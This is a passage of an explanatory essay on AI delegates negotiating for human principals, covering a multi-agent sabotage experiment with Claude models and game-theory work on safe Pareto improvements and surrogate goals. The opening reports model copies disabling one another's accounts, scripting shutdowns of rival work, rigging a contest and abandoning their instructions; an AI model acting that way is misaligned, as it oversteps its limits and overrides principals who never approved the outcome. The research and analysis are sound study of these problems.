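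In the experiment closest to a conflict between principals, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. Each soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work. Nothing in their instructions called for sabotage, so someone who had read only the instructions would have had little reason to expect it.

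Anthropic ran this conflict 120 times with each model, for up to four hours. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one delegate had locked the others out. In several runs, the Mythos 5 delegates agreed to hold a contest to decide which language performed best. In one, the delegate working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. If the delegates had been acting for three real principals, two of the principals would have lost through an agreement they had never approved.

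Anthropic concludes that neither greater intelligence nor good behaviour by individual models is enough to produce coordination. But Mythos 5 was the most successful model at pooling facts and at making peace, so better models seem to help. The experiments used only Claude models, often identical copies with similar prompts, and Anthropic expects delegates with more varied backgrounds to behave less alike. That should make simultaneous mistakes rarer but could also make truces harder to reach. Even from 120 runs among copies of Mythos 5, a principal can't learn how often Mythos 5 would make peace with another company's model.

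## Can principals improve an outcome they cannot predict?

Two principals who cannot predict how their delegates will bargain can still agree to make a failed negotiation less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives single combat as a historical precedent. When two champions fight in place of their armies, one side still wins, but far fewer people die.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, apply this idea to delegates. They call a change to the delegates' instructions a safe Pareto improvement if every principal is certain to do at least as well as under the original instructions. Let *Π(G)* be the outcome that the delegates reach in a game *G*. A new game *G′* is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if, with certainty and for every principal *i*,

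*uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G))*.

The principals don't have to know either outcome. They only need to know how the two are related.

### The demand game

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each sends a delegate, who can demand the desert or yield it, and can do either with or without an army. The first country's payoff comes first:

| | Demand, armed | Yield, armed | Demand, unarmed | Yield, unarmed |
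|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Yield, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Yield, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Both armed moves are better than both unarmed moves, whatever the other side does, so the delegates will bring armies and only the four cells in the top left matter. If both delegates demand the desert, the countries go to war and each gets −3. Each country would like to be the only one to demand it, so nobody can confidently predict what the delegates will do.

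The countries can instead tell their delegates to choose only between the unarmed moves, and to treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3 to each side:

| Delegates' choices | Real payoffs with armies | Payoffs in the new instructions | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only the first demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only the second demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
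| **Both yield** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates see the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that a clash now gives each country 1 instead of −3. If the delegates clash with probability *c*, each country gains 4*c* on average. This is never negative, so neither country has to know *c* to see that it can't lose. In the equilibrium where both delegates behave alike, for example, each demands the desert a quarter of the time. They clash in 1/16 of cases, and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

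Leaving the armies at home is not a safe improvement without the false payoff for a clash. With the real payoffs, an unarmed delegate would always do better by demanding, so both would demand and each country would get 1. A country whose delegate would otherwise have won the desert would get 1 instead of 2.

Each country's instructions must also depend on the other's. If one country sent an unarmed delegate unconditionally, the other could send an army and get 5. The countries can solve this problem by submitting programs that read each other's code. Each program plays the new game if the other program is identical and otherwise demands the desert with an army. A country that submits any other program gets at most 0, and neither country gets less than 0 in the new game, so neither can gain by switching.

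### The two assumptions

The argument that the delegates will play as before relies on two assumptions. The first is that delegates never use strictly dominated moves and that removing those moves doesn't change how they play. This assumption reduces the original game to its four armed outcomes.

The other assumption is that delegates play games with the same structure in the same way, once dominated moves are removed. Two games have the same structure, or are isomorphic, if their moves can be paired so that each player's payoffs in one game equal a positive multiple of its payoffs in the other, plus a constant. This assumption links the armed game to the unarmed one, so if both delegates would have demanded with armies, both will now demand without them.

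Neither assumption is about how well the delegates play. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the two are consistent by imagining delegates who look up every game in a book that recommends one move for each possible game structure. Two delegates with different books may clash often, but they will clash in the new game exactly when they would have clashed in the old one.

Real delegates may be less consistent. The assumption that they avoid dominated moves can fail if they can make their own commitments or will meet again. For instance, cooperating is dominated in a single prisoner's dilemma, but programs that play many rounds often cooperate.

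The assumption about structure fails if the names of the moves matter. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that one should treat any context that affects play as information separate from the moves and payoffs that define the game. The assumption then either doesn't apply or requires translating the context along with the moves. The theorem still holds, but it may apply to language models in few cases. Fish and colleagues' pricing delegates, for example, charged very different prices in the same market after a change in wording. A model might also notice that an unarmed clash is harmless and ignore the instruction to fear it. If only one delegate did so, it could demand the desert every time while the other yielded, and its principal would get 2 while the other principal got 0.

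### Substitute goals

A principal can sometimes use the same idea without the other side's help. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes giving a delegate a surrogate goal, which is an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what the principal values.

Suppose a blackmailer threatens to publish a company's customer records unless it pays $100. The company could build a delegate that objects just as strongly to having a worthless file published. If the delegate is equally likely to pay under either threat, and publishing the worthless file is slightly cheaper or less risky, the blackmailer will prefer to threaten to publish that file. The company then pays as often as before, but loses nothing when its delegate refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat.

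This works only if the delegate treats the two threats almost identically. If it pays 30% of the time to protect the records but only 20% of the time to protect the worthless file, the blackmailer expects $10 less from threatening the file and will probably go back to threatening the records. If it instead pays 40% of the time to protect the file, the company loses an extra $10 on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer give another one-sided example, in which two robots share a resource and also have to choose between two projects. The first robot has an incentive to steal the resource, so the second wastes effort guarding it. The first robot's owner can forbid stealing, which makes the guarding unnecessary. But the ban would change the payoffs in the dispute over the projects, and the second owner might fear a worse result. The first owner therefore also changes the robot's goals so that the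 dispute keeps its old structure.

An owner able to make commitments could instead demand its favourite project, but Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the other side may retaliate against an unfair commitment, as people often do in the ultimatum game. They argue that it has no reason to resist a change that can't hurt it.

### Why would a principal agree?

A principal who expects to win may see little benefit in making a clash less damaging, and may worry that agreeing to this will encourage the other side to bargain harder. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies principals who have beliefs about which programs the others will submit and who choose the program with the highest expected payoff.

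In one example, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first slot gives their principals payoffs of 3 and 1, the second gives them 1 and 3, and the third gives each of them 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each principal may think the other will probably give way, and so submit a program that insists on its own favourite slot. If both do this, both beliefs are wrong and there is no meeting.

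DiGiovanni and colleagues let each principal wrap its program in a second one that can renegotiate. Each wrapper works out what the two original programs would do. If the result is inefficient and both wrappers propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, each wrapper does what its original program would have done. For example, if both original programs are stubborn and both wrappers propose the third slot, the principals would meet in that slot and each would get 1 instead of 0.

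DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding a wrapper to a program never lowers the principal's expected payoff, provided the principal is sure that nobody will punish it for using one. No punishment means that if the programs fail to renegotiate, the other side treats the wrapped program exactly as it would have treated the original.

The improvement is safe only if it doesn't change what the principals demand, which is hard to guarantee because a safety net can encourage risk-taking. In the earlier example of two delegates who could each demand 60% or 40% of a resource, the higher demand was worth making only if the other side was less than 20% likely to make it too. If a safety net gave each side 30% after a clash, that threshold would rise to 50%. Two principals who would otherwise have demanded 40% and split the resource evenly might now both demand 60% and end up with 30% each.

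The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering two versions of this requirement. The first is that a delegate must demand the same amount whether or not the other side joins the arrangement. The second is that it must demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the other side would refuse to join. A delegate that asks everyone for 60% meets the first version, but it fails the second if it would have asked for only 50% with no hope of a safety net. The group has not settled which version is necessary.

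Showing that new instructions are better than the default doesn't show that they are better than every alternative, a further problem that Oesterheld has raised and the Center on Long-Term Risk also discusses. A principal that can rewrite its delegate's goals might prefer some third option. DiGiovanni and colleagues' approach partly avoids this problem because a principal can add a wrapper to any program it was considering.

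### Which improvement should they choose?

There may be several safe improvements, and the principals may disagree about which is best. Suppose the two countries could also agree that an unarmed clash gives the whole desert to the first country. Both would still prefer this to war, but the second country would rather keep the original arrangement. If each insists on the arrangement it prefers, they face the same kind of problem they were trying to solve.

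Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a principal can accept whichever safe improvement the other side wants, since even the one the principal likes less usually removes the worst outcome. Accepting it gives up part of the gain, and the other side may learn to expect the concession.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution that doesn't require one side to give in. Each program submits a set of acceptable outcomes, and the programs choose an efficient one from the overlap. Each principal adds to its program's set outcomes that give the other side only as much as it would get in its least favourite efficient outcome. In the meeting example that is 1, which the other side could have had by giving way completely, so offering it gives the other side little reason to be stubborn, whereas offering 2 would give it a reason. If both principals do this, each gets at least 1.

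The proof assumes that neither side responds to these additions by bargaining harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues did this work, has since acknowledged a flaw in the published program, which makes the fallback offer unconditionally and so leaves an opponent with little to lose by becoming more aggressive. The group thinks a conditional offer would probably fix this but has not yet confirmed it formally.

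### Promises that others can check

A delegate's goals are hard to inspect, so the other side may doubt that it fears a harmless clash. A contract that pays the delegate according to the false payoffs could help if the delegate is human, but pay doesn't motivate software. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for safe improvements that rely only on promises an observer can check afterwards. The simplest such promise is not to use certain moves. They also study promises that depend on what each side would have done by default, but these require the players to credibly reveal their default choices.

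Another option is a token game, in which the players announce moves that have no effect by themselves and then carry out whatever they agreed to do after each combination. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments to this method. Their example is a game of chicken in which the second player can also concede. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second player nothing, so the second player would never do it by default. But the total of 8 is more than any other outcome provides, and the first player can share it:

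| Announced moves | Default payoffs | New payoffs | What the players then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots, with a 5/12 chance that both dare and a 7/12 chance that both swerve |
| **Only the first dares** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | The second concedes and the first pays 3 |
| **Only the second dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The second concedes and the first pays 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The second concedes and the first pays 4 |

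Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the two games have the same structure and the players should announce the moves they would have made. The players don't have to pretend that a harmless outcome is harmful. An observer can check that they made the right payments and, if they draw lots publicly, that they followed the result.

Such promises don't help in every game. In the demand game, nobody can improve on the outcomes that give the countries 2 and 0, or 0 and 2, without hurting one of them, so any new game must leave payoffs of 2 and 0 unchanged. Multiplying by one number and adding another can leave both 2 and 0 unchanged only if it leaves every payoff unchanged, including the −3 from a clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer's method avoids this limit because the delegates act on payoffs that differ from the real ones.

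Sauerberg and Oesterheld also suggest bringing in an outside investor. In a version of chicken without the option to concede, two daring players get −9 each, and every other outcome gives them a total of 6. The players agree never to carry out a clash. If both announce "dare", they instead choose an outcome worth 6 and pay the investor 24, which leaves them sharing a loss of 18, the same as in a real clash. If each player dares one time in six, the investor's claim is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. If the players sell the claim at that price beforehand, their average total rises from 5.33 to 6. For this to be safe, the investor must have no influence over the players, and the players must not learn the price before they choose, since it could reveal how likely the investor thinks a clash is.

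### Rules imposed by a third party

A platform or regulator could instead restrict which delegates the principals may use, as Madmon and Tennenholtz propose. In their contract example, both principals would still choose cheap models if a mediator banned the pricing tool. The ban would raise their total payoff from 7.80 to 8.47, but it wouldn't be a Pareto improvement because the second principal's payoff would fall from 3.90 to 3.85.

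A payment could make the ban better for both principals than no ban. If the first principal, who gets 4.62 under the ban, had to pay the second 0.10, the first would get 4.52 and the second 3.95. The mediator could also ban both the tool and the cheap models, which would leave both principals better off than with no ban, though the first would gain almost nothing.

A mediator doesn't need the principals' consent, so it can choose rules that help one side at the other's expense. Whether the rules have the intended effect depends on how the principals and their delegates respond. Their response is easy to calculate in Madmon and Tennenholtz's table, which has only one equilibrium, but much harder when there are several.

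Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends safe improvements to decisions about which game other people will play. The chooser can sometimes infer that one game is sure to turn out better than another without being able to predict the outcome of either. The chooser can use their own standard of "better" instead of requiring a Pareto improvement for the players. A platform could use this method to compare two sets of auction rules without assuming that bidders will reach the best equilibrium under each, though in many cases neither set will be certain to be better.

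Third parties can also make safe improvements easier. A court could enforce a contract that takes effect only once both principals have signed it, so neither has to commit first. But restrictions meant for other purposes can hinder such improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an AI system whose developer forbids it to change its values without human approval, so it can't adopt a substitute goal in a crisis if it can't reach a human. The group suggests an exception for such cases, but this could be dangerous if the system misjudged or abused it.

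### What researchers have tested

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games, with random payoffs and three to nine moves per player, to measure how often safe improvements exist. Instructions with altered payoffs, like those in the demand game, offered an improvement in 6.4% of the games. Plain token games offered one in 9.0%, and token games with payments in 46.3%.

The last figure mostly reflects games where only one player could gain from a token game with payments. These made up 33% of all the games, while both players could gain in about 13%. Payments also made the players disagree more often about which improvement was best. Among the games where both could gain, they had the same favourite in 97% with altered payoffs, but only 37% with token games and payments.

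Random tables are a poor guide to how often real negotiations allow such improvements, because people in a real dispute may know of a less harmful substitute for fighting that a random table would rarely contain. The simulations also took the two assumptions as given, so they did not test whether language models satisfy them.

The evidence on language models is much thinner. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports, from informal experience, that current models mostly reason poorly about safe improvements, even with plenty of background material. It plans to test whether models recognise a safe improvement, suggest one when it would clearly help, and avoid hasty commitments that would rule one out.

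A model could pass all of these tests and still be a bad delegate for this purpose, because it may explain a substitute goal correctly but not act on it. A more direct test would put the same delegate through many matched negotiations, half with a threat to something its principal values and half with a threat to the substitute. Researchers could then compare how often it gives in and how much it concedes in the two halves. They would have to repeat the test with different wordings and opponents, and again whenever the supplier updated the model.
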